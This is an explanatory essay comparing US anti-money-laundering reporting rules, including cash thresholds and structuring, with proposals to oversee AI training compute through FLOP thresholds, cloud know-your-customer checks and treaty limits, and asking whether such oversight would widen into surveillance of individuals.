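# Anti-money-laundering rules as a precedent: would oversight of AI computing power widen into surveillance of individuals?

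## How bank reporting works and what compute oversight would copy from it

Anti-money-laundering rules require private businesses, especially banks, to identify their customers and report some of those customers' activity to the government. Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income. In the United States, the rules rest on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which lets the Treasury require financial firms and some other businesses to keep records and file reports that help detect money laundering, tax evasion and other crimes, according to FinCEN's *The Bank Secrecy Act*. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that writes the detailed rules and receives the reports.

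Since 2023, governments and researchers have adopted or proposed duties similar to bank reporting for compute, the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence. These duties would fall on AI developers and companies that rent out chips, and would focus on the training of very large models. Bank reporting also began as an obligation on large institutions, but it came to cover ordinary people's transactions. Would compute oversight also widen to cover individuals?

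### One customer and $9,500 in cash

A bank's duties start when someone opens an account. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require the bank to establish who the customer is and, if the customer is a company, who ultimately owns or controls it (the beneficial owner). A US bank must also assess how risky its customers are, check the riskier ones more closely, keep monitoring accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government (Egan and Heim, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, 2023).

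Suppose a customer who has passed these checks deposits $9,500 in cash at her branch on Monday, and again on Tuesday, Thursday and Friday, for a total of $38,000.

The bank first adds up the cash. It must file a currency transaction report whenever one person's cash deposits, or cash withdrawals, total more than $10,000 in a business day, whatever the reason for the transaction. It must also take identification, such as a Social Security number and a driver's licence, even from people who have no account there, as FinCEN's *Notice to Customers* explains. None of the four deposits requires a report, but if the customer had deposited another $600 on Monday afternoon, the bank would have had to report the day's total of $10,100.

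The bank must also judge whether to file a suspicious activity report. It has to file one when one or more transactions involve at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, among other things, that the customer designed them to avoid a report. The four deposits total more than $5,000, so the decision depends on whether the bank has reason for suspicion. FinCEN (2025), in answers to common questions issued jointly with the federal bank regulators, wrote that amounts close to $10,000 are not enough by themselves. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, has almost the same case, in which a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The manual tells banks not to assume an offence and to look into the account's history and the nature of the transactions.

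The bank's monitoring system flags the deposits, and an employee reviews them. If the customer runs a restaurant and has deposited about $9,500 in takings on most days for years, the matter can end there, and the bank need not record why it filed no report. But if she lives on a salary, has never deposited cash before, and asked the teller on Monday how much she could bring in without paperwork, the bank has reason to suspect her. It then has 30 days from when it first noticed the facts to send a report to FinCEN. A bank that has not identified a suspect has up to 60 days.

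The bank must keep the report secret from the customer, which makes it awkward to ask her about the money. In September 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators issued a joint statement on confidentiality in such conversations. NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors, lists the statement in its *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*.

The suspected offence is structuring, which means splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. It has been a federal crime since 1986. Structuring is illegal even when the money was earned legally, because the offence is the intent to avoid the report. In one example from FinCEN's leaflet, a man sells his truck for $15,000 in cash and deposits the money in two halves to avoid the report. He risks up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Both maximums double if the structuring involves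 more than $100,000 in twelve months or accompanies another crime. The legal definition covers deposits at several banks over several days, so a person can break the law without depositing more than $10,000 at any one bank.

A more careful customer might buy money orders with the cash instead of depositing it. The threshold is lower for these purchases, and a bank must take identification and keep a record when someone buys such instruments with $3,000 or more in cash. FFIEC describes signs that people are trying to stay under that threshold too, such as sequentially numbered money orders in the same handwriting.

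Banks have to catch structuring, which means splitting a large transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting threshold. They therefore can't just count large transactions, and they monitor the deposits of customers who have done nothing unusual, though they report few of them. Much of the disagreement about compute is over whether oversight of chips would also require monitoring ordinary users.

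In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher dollar thresholds for both kinds of report, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

### Counting computation

A developer trains an AI model by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal values step by step. Each answer to a user then takes far less computation than training did, although the answers to hundreds of millions of users can add up to more.

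The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A training run has a total number of FLOP, while a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance that a car has travelled; a chip's FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, 10^23 being a 1 followed by 23 zeros. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives the standard way to estimate a total from the hardware:

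**total FLOP = chips × speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their top speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* treats 30% as a reasonable baseline. Well-run projects do better. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training methods, cites systems research that reached 50% even for models with a trillion parameters.

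Take 16 H100s, the H100 being an AI chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022. Each performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed. At half utilisation, over a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, they yield:

**16 × 10^15 × 0.5 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP**

At 30% utilisation the result would be 1.5 × 10^23. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, would roughly double either figure. The European Commission's guidelines describe a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. That is just under 5 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, which supports the assumption of 50% utilisation.

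Sixteen is also the most H100s that anyone would be allowed to keep outside a monitored facility under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Such a cluster costs about $500,000, by the paper's estimate.

Existing law applies to much larger quantities of compute. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, measured in FLOP, or a size of chip cluster, above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a general-purpose model above it must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Sixteen H100s would take 40 years to reach that threshold. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 2,600 H100s, which would cost some $80 million at Scher and colleagues'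 price. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office.

Regulators chose training compute as a measure because it is a usable proxy for a model's capability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that compute correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold applies to the developers with the most money. They add that the measure is imperfect because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

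Most AI developers rent their chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and the banking model fits this arrangement most closely. A cloud provider bills by the hour for each chip, so it can work out a customer's total FLOP without looking at their data. It could identify large customers as a bank identifies depositors, count their FLOP as a bank counts cash, and report those who match a high-risk profile, which is roughly what Egan and Heim propose.

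Compute oversight would also face customers who stay under the reporting threshold, like the bank customer who deposits $9,500. Imagine a developer who rents 1,400 H100s from each of two providers for 90 days. Each provider counts about 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25, but the combined total exceeds it. Splitting AI workloads to stay below a compute threshold is called compute structuring. It helps the developer only if both halves can contribute to one model. Cash has no equivalent condition, because two deposits of $9,500 add up to $19,000 even if they are in different banks.

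| | Cash at a US bank | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Cash in or out in one business day | FLOP that go into training a model |
| Where the line is | More than $10,000 | More than 10^25 FLOP in the EU |
| Who holds the records | The bank | The developer and any cloud provider |
| Who receives the report | FinCEN | The European Commission |
| Reports that depend on judgement | Suspicious activity reports, from $5,000 | High-risk customers of cloud providers, in Egan and Heim's proposal |
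| How to stay under the line | Structuring | Compute structuring |

### Why both are chokepoints

Governments put these duties on banks, and might put them on cloud providers and chipmakers, because each sits at a chokepoint, a stage that an activity must pass through and that few firms control. Large sums of cash are bulky and hard to spend unnoticed. A criminal can smuggle the cash abroad or mix it with an honest business's takings. Otherwise, FFIEC reasons, the criminal has to turn it into accounts, investments or other more respectable forms, and will probably split it into smaller sums to do so. Watching banks is therefore easier than watching everyone who handles cash.

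*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons to govern AI through compute. Training an advanced model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and software are easy to copy. A chip's output can be measured. The supply chain for advanced chips is also extremely narrow, with a single company dominating some of the steps. In that respect, compute is a far tighter chokepoint than American banking, which has thousands of institutions.

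But it is a chokepoint only for large models. Heim and colleagues mention AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. On the calculation above, 16 H100s could do that in under five months. The researchers conclude that compute may be the wrong tool for governing small specialised models with dangerous abilities, because rules that covered them would also cover many harmless models of the same size.

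### Four ways a reporting duty can widen

People who say that bank reporting has widened, or that compute oversight would, may mean different kinds of change. It helps to separate four of them, because a rule can widen in one way while staying the same or narrowing in another.

1. **More kinds of business must report.** In the United States the duty to report suspicious activity falls on banks and eight other kinds of business, including casinos, insurers and stockbrokers. A compute rule for cloud providers could spread to chip dealers or to universities with their own clusters.
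2. **Smaller amounts count.** A government can lower its main threshold, or add a lower one for a particular case, like the $3,000 line for money orders. For compute this would mean moving from 10^25 FLOP towards what a small company or a hobbyist can afford.
3. **The data serve new purposes.** Officials may use reports that they collected against one kind of crime to pursue another. Records of who trains large models could similarly end up in export enforcement or tax inquiries, with no change in who reports or what they send.
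4. **More people's records are collected.** This often follows from a change in the law, but it can happen without one. As prices rise, more ordinary transactions exceed a fixed sum in dollars, and as chips get cheaper, more developers can exceed a fixed number of FLOP.

Whether oversight becomes surveillance of individuals depends most directly on whose records the state obtains. Requiring more businesses to report, or lowering the reporting thresholds, matters mainly because it can give the state records about individuals. A rule extended from three cloud companies to thirty would be wider, but it might still cover no private individuals. Using existing records for a new purpose can make them more intrusive even if their number stays the same.

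Writers give three main answers to whether compute oversight would reach individuals. Some expect it would, because evasion would move to ever smaller actors and the rules would expand to cover them. Others think oversight can stay confined to a few large firms. Heim and colleagues expect that know-your-customer (KYC) checks on direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers. A third group thinks preventing dangerous AI requires controlling small clusters too. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose a 16-chip limit, though they consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable.

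## The argument that compute oversight would widen as bank reporting did

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, which any computer can do. In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023) therefore argues that rules on AI development could not apply only to large companies. Researchers have often reached the same performance by very different methods, so they would respond to a rule against one method by switching to another. A limit on a model's parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, would fail because the next advance might be a group of small models that communicate, or a model spread over many computers. Togelius concludes that "any kind of effective AI regulation would need to regulate personal computing". Some authority would have to monitor what people run on their laptops and phones,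 and keep revising its definition of advanced AI as the methods changed.

Oversight of computing power is usually compared with control of nuclear weapons, but Togelius thinks the comparison is poor. A bomb takes uranium, centrifuges that few manufacturers build, billions of dollars and thousands of people, so outsiders can see when a programme is under way. People also don't need reactors at home, but they do much of their talking and writing through personal computers, so an agency that monitored those computers would see a great deal of their lives.

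This argument is about what a rule must cover to work, not about gradual widening. Togelius calls regulation of the underlying technology "not so much a slippery slope as an abyss". The argument has less force against a rule with modest aims. A government that wanted notice of only the largest training runs would have no reason to look at laptops. A home computer with a tenth of one H100's speed would take more than 6,000 years to reach the European threshold. Personal computers would matter at that level only if thousands of owners pooled their machines or training came to need far less computing power.

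### Checking every customer to find the foreign ones

In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI* likened this duty to those of banks. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, objected in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024). It told the department that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign until it has checked all of them, so Americans would also have to hand over their details. The group compared this to the information that banks collect on accounts and transactions.

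The proposal set no minimum size. It covered any service, including free trials, on which a consumer could run software of their choosing. It would have applied from the first day to someone who rented a small server to store family photographs.

The argument is right that a rule for one class of customer requires testing every customer. How intrusive the test is depends on what information it requires. A provider already has a name, an address and a card number for most of the people it bills, so the main additions would be proof of identity, years of storage and easier access for officials. A rule that sorts customers by how much compute they rent requires less, because billing records already show this. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required identity checks only on customers who rented enough compute to train one of the large models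 that the bill covered.

### Thresholds and how developers get under them

Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, thinks a size threshold creates a different problem. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in October 2024, he argues that publishing a threshold shows anyone who wants to avoid identification how to do compute structuring. Splitting a training run into three or four parts might be enough to stay below the threshold.

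Ball thought it unlikely that millions of home computers would ever train a leading model together, and he did not know whether a developer could split a run between data centres with different owners. But he expected methods for distributed training to improve whether or not anyone meant to evade a rule, because nearly everyone in the field would benefit from them. Large companies can't always get enough electricity at one site, and most universities have a few hundred chips at best.

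Ball had made a broader case that April, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law of 2010, puts stricter rules on bigger banks, but banks still generally want to grow. AI developers, by contrast, try to use less compute even when no rule gives them a reason to, because it is a cost. That leaves a regulator with two choices. It can keep raising the threshold to match the most advanced models, but smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities below it. Or it can leave the threshold alone, which will cover more and more of the industry as computation gets cheaper. Ball rejects both, but neither involves lowering the threshold, and raising it would make the rule less likely to reach individuals.

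Ball's best evidence that evasion widens rules comes from export controls on compute itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) recounts how the Biden administration began in October 2022 by restricting China's access to a narrow range of products, a policy it called "small yard, high fence". Smugglers and middlemen moved chips to China anyway, and within about two years the administration had issued a framework for large chip clusters and the most advanced models worldwide. But this widening affected governments and the builders of large data centres rather than hobbyists, and the Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

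Ball also considers adding a small processor to AI chips that could check their computations for malicious uses. He thinks this would be a security hole at the least, and at worst "a backdoor giving government the option to surveil all AI computing" on those chips. He points to Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks, partly through access that the law required companies to build in for police wiretaps. Monitored chips could also push users towards an underground market, since people can already run capable models on their own hardware.

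No working version of such a chip exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into wide use. How much officials could see would depend on the design. One proposal adapts the performance counters that H100s already have, which record quantities such as the number of operations. Another puts a guard processor between the chip and the outside world, where it monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. It is meant to count FLOP reliably, but it comes much closer to what Ball fears, because only its programming would stop it from inspecting the instructions and data as well.

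Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the widest claim. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that AI is a combination of devices, networks, data and software, rather than a separate thing that anyone could govern. In his view, governing AI presumes control over all of these, including chip production, cloud providers and the internet. His research group, the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that a worldwide pause in AI development, if it worked, would mean "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide" (ICT is information and communications technology). The group doubts that a pause would work, because states would have strong reasons to defect.

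A pause is a much more demanding policy than a reporting duty. A compute threshold also avoids part of Mueller's objection, since a provider can count operations without deciding what AI is. The provider still has to tell AI training apart from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari reports that software has done this with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, without reading anyone's data. However, nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. The software would also have to examine the workloads of customers who have nothing to do with AI.

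### The argument in four steps

These objections supply most of the parts of an argument that compute oversight would follow the course of bank reporting.

1. A government puts a duty on a few large firms. In the European Union this has already happened. It would be the wrong starting point for a rule that included small customers from the outset, as the Commerce Department's proposal did, because individuals would then be covered without any widening.

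2. Developers who want to avoid the duty move below the threshold. This is an empirical claim, partly about technology and partly about motive. Evidence that split training costs more than compliance, or produces much worse models, would refute it. So would years of serious investigation that turned up few avoiders. That second kind of evidence is hard to get at present because, as Ansari notes, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

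3. The authority lowers the threshold or makes more kinds of business report. This is a prediction about politics. An authority that knew of widespread evasion and left the threshold where it was, or raised it, would count against the prediction. It might also add up each customer's use across providers, much as US law treats deposits at several banks as one case of structuring. The threshold would then stay where it was, but providers would have to identify fairly small customers in order to match their records.

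4. The avoiders move again and the authority follows, until the rule covers individuals. Even if steps 2 and 3 have happened once, this doesn't follow. At every smaller scale, computation must still be useful to the avoiders and worrying to the authority. Evidence of a floor, a size of cluster below which nobody can train anything that alarms a government, would refute it.

The fourth step has some theoretical support. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a dangerous capability. The cost of reproducing it falls, more people find it worth acquiring, and enforcement gets harder. But in the model the burden can also exceed what the authorities can sustain, so the controls might collapse before they reached individuals.

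Courts could also stop the process. *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that the US Constitution allows the government to demand objective figures, such as the processing power used or the length of a training run, but that forcing providers to build backdoors would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If judges agreed, they would block the inspection that Ball fears but might still allow a count of everyone's FLOP.

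### Evasion and stored records are separate mechanisms

The third step needs an explanation of why voters or legislators would accept a stricter rule they did not want at first. The law professor Eugene Volokh offered one in a 2003 article, which he later serialised on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. His example in *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) is a ban on marijuana, but the same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose that people must choose between no rule, a lightly enforced threshold and strict monitoring, and that any change needs 55% support. Only 50% prefer strict monitoring to no rule, so it fails, but 60% prefer the light threshold to no rule, so it passes.

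Developers then flout the light threshold. A fifth of the public never wanted a rule, but dislikes an ignored law even more than a strict one. With their votes, strict monitoring now beats the light threshold by 60% to 40%, though nobody's preferences have changed. A proposal to return to no rule would get only 50%, so strict monitoring stays. Volokh invented the percentages, and says that other mixes of opinion would produce no slope. He adds that a ban tends to drive out the law-abiding first, which leaves a less sympathetic group for voters to consider.

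The other mechanism does not depend on evasion. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, Volokh imagines a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. In his example, only 42% of the public would pay for cameras with face recognition and permanent archives, but 56% would pay for simple ones whose tapes the police soon wipe. Once the simple cameras are up, adding face recognition and permanent archives costs little, and support for doing so rises to 60%. Data that a government has already gathered can make its next step cheaper in the same way. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the purposes of bank reporting shifted after the collection had begun.

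The Consumer Choice Center worried mainly that providers would keep names, payment details and internet addresses for years, and that hackers could steal them. The proposal also offered exemptions to providers that cooperated voluntarily with investigations of cyberattacks, and the group expected companies to hand over more than the law required.

Evasion and new uses of stored records call for different evidence and safeguards. Proof that nobody can usefully split a training run would refute the argument from evasion, but the stored records could still be put to new uses. Deleting the records early would guard against new uses but would not address evasion. The two mechanisms can also combine, because new uses of the records would expose far more people if evasion had already pushed the threshold down to small users.

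### Who draws the comparison with banks

Of the critics described here, only the Consumer Choice Center compares compute oversight directly with bank reporting, and it refers to the data banks collect today, not to how their duties grew. Togelius reaches a similar conclusion through a comparison with nuclear weapons. Ball warns in Hyperdimensional that attempts at control could drive development out of sight, as in the War on Drugs. The Internet Governance Project recalls the US government's long effort to keep strong encryption away from civilians. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, fears authoritarian control over computation and open-source software.

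In *Offshore*, the fullest comparison with money laundering, Nussbaum (2023) expects AI companies to avoid strict rules as rich people avoid tax, by spreading their business over several countries. A holding company in Bermuda might license a model from an Irish firm, run it in a rented data centre in Brazil and send the profits to Guernsey. Governments would respond by deputising large technology companies to enforce the rules, as they did with banks, and by forming joint task forces with other countries. Nussbaum admits that this may not work very well. But this kind of evasion relies on laxer countries rather than smaller computers, so a government trying to stop it would put pressure on those countries before considering a lower computing threshold at home.

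## The argument that compute oversight can stay confined to large developers

Some supporters of compute oversight have borrowed directly from bank rules, and they expect the result to stay narrow. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published their know-your-customer scheme in October 2023, partly to close a gap in American export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American cloud provider. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, but nobody can recall a chip that has left the country. They wanted providers to identify their largest customers.

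### How the scheme would work

The government and the industry would first agree on a threshold near the training compute of the largest models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and they expected only a handful of models to reach the threshold at first.

The provider would then keep a running total for each customer. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a start-up rents 4,000 H100s. At half utilisation, it would trigger the warnings after about 29 and 46 days and reach the threshold after 58, by which time the provider must have finished its checks or cut the customer off. Few customers would take a provider by surprise, because chips are scarce and an order of this size usually involves negotiations with a sales team.

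The checks resemble those for a company's bank account. The start-up would supply proof of incorporation, a list of its directors and a short account of what it wants the compute for. Its key staff and beneficial owners would give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The scheme would collect some personal details from the beginning, but only from people who run or own a company that spends millions of dollars on chips.

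After that, the provider would monitor the customer's pattern of use without looking at its code or data. It already knows the number and type of chips the customer rents and how they are connected. Training also tends to look different from everyday use. Heim and colleagues explain that a cluster answering users' questions needs constant internet traffic, while one training a model mostly reads data stored nearby. If the start-up had said it would only run a finished model but its chips seemed to be training one, the provider would ask why. Egan and Heim admit that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Some providers even sell services designed so that they can't see the customer's data.

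The provider would report customers who match a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggest possible signs such as presence on a US sanctions list, funding from an unclear source, directors who work with research institutions in a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than the leading models need. The government would write this profile, so it could broaden the reporting without changing the threshold.

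### What they took from banking

Most banks ignored anti-money-laundering reporting rules until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, after which reports rose sharply. Egan and Heim, who use banking as a model for compute oversight, conclude that a compute regulator should be willing to impose serious penalties early and might pay employees who report violations.

They also expect structuring. They date the US law against it to the Patriot Act of 2001, but Congress made it a crime in 1986, a year after the Boston penalty, so in banking, stricter law followed soon after serious enforcement. They want each compute provider to look for one customer posing as several, and providers to compare records with each other. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Congress might have to allow them. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, could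 help because it lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others.

This remedy requires records on customers below the threshold. A developer who splits a training run equally among three providers uses only a third of the threshold at each, which is too little to trigger even the 50% warning. To catch a split among ten providers, each would have to record customers at a tenth of the threshold. At GPT-4's estimated cost, a tenth is still $5 million, so providers could detect much of the compute structuring without identifying hobbyists.

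### Why they expect few customers to be affected

Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, so they can find their largest users without monitoring everyone more closely. Heim and Egan made the same point in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a later comment on export controls. A bank, by contrast, has to examine small deposits for signs that they belong together.

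Egan and Heim also predict that most customers will use a tiny fraction of the threshold and a few will far exceed it, because a leading model takes vastly more computation than an ordinary one. If they are right, the exact threshold matters little, and few honest customers will come close to it.

A further argument against covering every AI model is that doing so would burden the industry and produce "too much information to be useful". The authority would therefore have its own reason to keep the scheme narrow, but that reason is weaker if it can store reports cheaply and search them later.

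One of their broader suggestions is to combine the scheme with a 2021 order by President Trump on identity checks for cloud accounts, with light checks on all customers and full checks only on those near the threshold. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, to which the Consumer Choice Center objected, grew out of that order. Heim and colleagues later recommended checks only on direct buyers of large amounts of compute, which would spare ordinary customers.

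The other suggestion is that the scheme might eventually cover chip sellers and companies that train models on their own chips. That would bring in more kinds of business, but still only large users. Duties on running models, rather than training them, could reach many more customers. The 2023 scheme mentioned such duties as a possibility but did not include them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should have legal obligations related to both the development and the deployment of AI.

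### A first filter

Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, as supporters of thresholds acknowledge. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. They explain that more training compute usually reduces a model's errors on its training task, fewer errors usually mean greater capability, and greater capability usually means greater risk.

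They would therefore use the threshold only as a first filter. A developer above it would notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine which safety measures it needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full assessment. The EU's AI Act also lets a developer above the threshold show that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. This lets the Commission deal with a worrying small model without lowering the threshold for everyone.

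The filter spares small developers because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. They add that a developer who uses less compute to avoid the rule will usually get a weaker model, which concerns the regulator less. That is a good answer to this kind of avoidance, but not to compute structuring, in which the developer uses the full amount and hides the total.

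Heim and Koessler generally oppose using a threshold alone to determine a company's final obligations. They make an exception for know-your-customer duties on large compute providers because those duties affect only a handful of companies. That reason would no longer apply if the duties spread to many small providers.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* goes further and argues that thresholds reduce the burden of regulation. The essay was written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and questioned whether rules should depend on computation at all, rather than on a system's actual risks. It argues that without a threshold for deciding which models to test, every new model would need slow and expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which large companies could afford and many start-ups could not. Other possible criteria, such as the number of users, are often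 known only after release, when it may be too late.

This is a strong argument against testing every model. It is weaker against critics such as Togelius, who object to regulating the technology at all, because their alternative to a threshold is no required testing. It is also a reason to start with a high threshold, but not evidence that the threshold would stay high. The essay leaves open whether thresholds should eventually fall as dangerous capabilities spread to smaller models.

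### What would raise the threshold

Egan and Heim want officials and the industry to review the threshold regularly and adjust it. More efficient algorithms might justify lowering it, while better regulation, or a society better able to handle AI, might justify raising it. They did not say in 2023 how to weigh these reasons against each other.

By 2025 Heim had taken a clearer position. He co-wrote the report by Erben and colleagues, which recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and aiming it at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Once a dangerous capability took little compute to develop, they would rely first on other kinds of regulation and lower the threshold only as a "last resort".

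The regulator's own workload is probably the strongest practical pressure to raise a threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that each assessment takes expert staff, so an office that must examine hundreds of models has good reason to want fewer. This pressure is much weaker if the office only files the notices it receives. Test results could also be a reason to raise the threshold. Transformer suggests doing so if the first models tested above it show nothing dangerous, but officials would then have to take responsibility for exempting such models.

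Setting the threshold by formula would avoid a new decision each time it needed to change. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold of a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which would rise automatically as leading developers used more. They note that developers might find it harder to plan, and that a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. They lean towards continuous review by a specialist body instead.

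The EU is an early test, since the AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had called for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. It also reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months.

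A fixed threshold covers more developers each year as chips get cheaper, and raising it takes an official decision. Delay therefore makes the narrow oversight that Egan and Heim expect less likely. So far the newly covered developers are companies with millions of dollars to spend, so the threshold is still far from covering individuals.

### Where the danger would have to arise

Heim and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute capabilities. Some dangers may come from a model that is well ahead of all the others, for instance if it can break into systems that nobody has yet learned to defend. The threshold for oversight can then rise with the most advanced models, so it need only ever cover a few companies. Other dangers may come from a fixed ability, such as guiding an amateur through the production of a biological weapon. That ability could remain dangerous even when a model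 that has it costs a hundredth as much to train.

The argument for narrow oversight holds only if the worst dangers depend on how capable a model is compared with others, or if dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability appear first in the largest models and leave time to prepare. In the second case, officials would learn about a new danger from a few large developers, and society would have built defences by the time small developers could reproduce it. Egan and Heim would leave dangerous small models to other safeguards, such as cooperation with industry against cyberattacks and intelligence work on people who might misuse the models.

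Cohere, an AI company with an interest in how governments regulate its models, argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Erben and colleagues agree that the connection between a model's initial training and its capabilities has weakened, partly because developers now get better results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. They write that compute thresholds would stop working if developers could keep improving existing models at little cost, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. If it did happen, lowering the threshold would not help, because it would swamp the regulator with models and still fail to pick out the most advanced ones. A regulator who followed their reasoning would instead look for a different measure.

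Biology is the hardest case for a high threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, instead of 10^26. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, a training run of that size would cost about $70,000. They doubt that a compute threshold suits specialised biological tools, because data quality matters more than compute and the threshold would cover too many developers. But they accept that a general threshold below the level of the most advanced models could be justified if society adapts too slowly to what AI can do.

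## The argument that preventing dangerous AI requires control of small clusters too

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wants to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. It thinks that building one with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. It also believes that the worst danger arises at a fixed level of capability, that people would get no second chance after reaching it, and that anyone who reached it, anywhere, would endanger everyone else. MIRI therefore wants rules that also cover people who might reach that level with far fewer chips than the largest developers have.

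Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty for this purpose in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and it would stay in force until researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The team acknowledged that neither government was worried enough to sign.

### What the treaty would restrict

The treaty's training limits are far below those in existing law. The times in this table come from Scher and colleagues and assume 8-bit arithmetic at half utilisation. The costs are based on an estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

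| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed | Up to a week | Up to $10,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | A week to two years | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years | More than $1 million |

The ban would start at a tenth of the European Union's threshold. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

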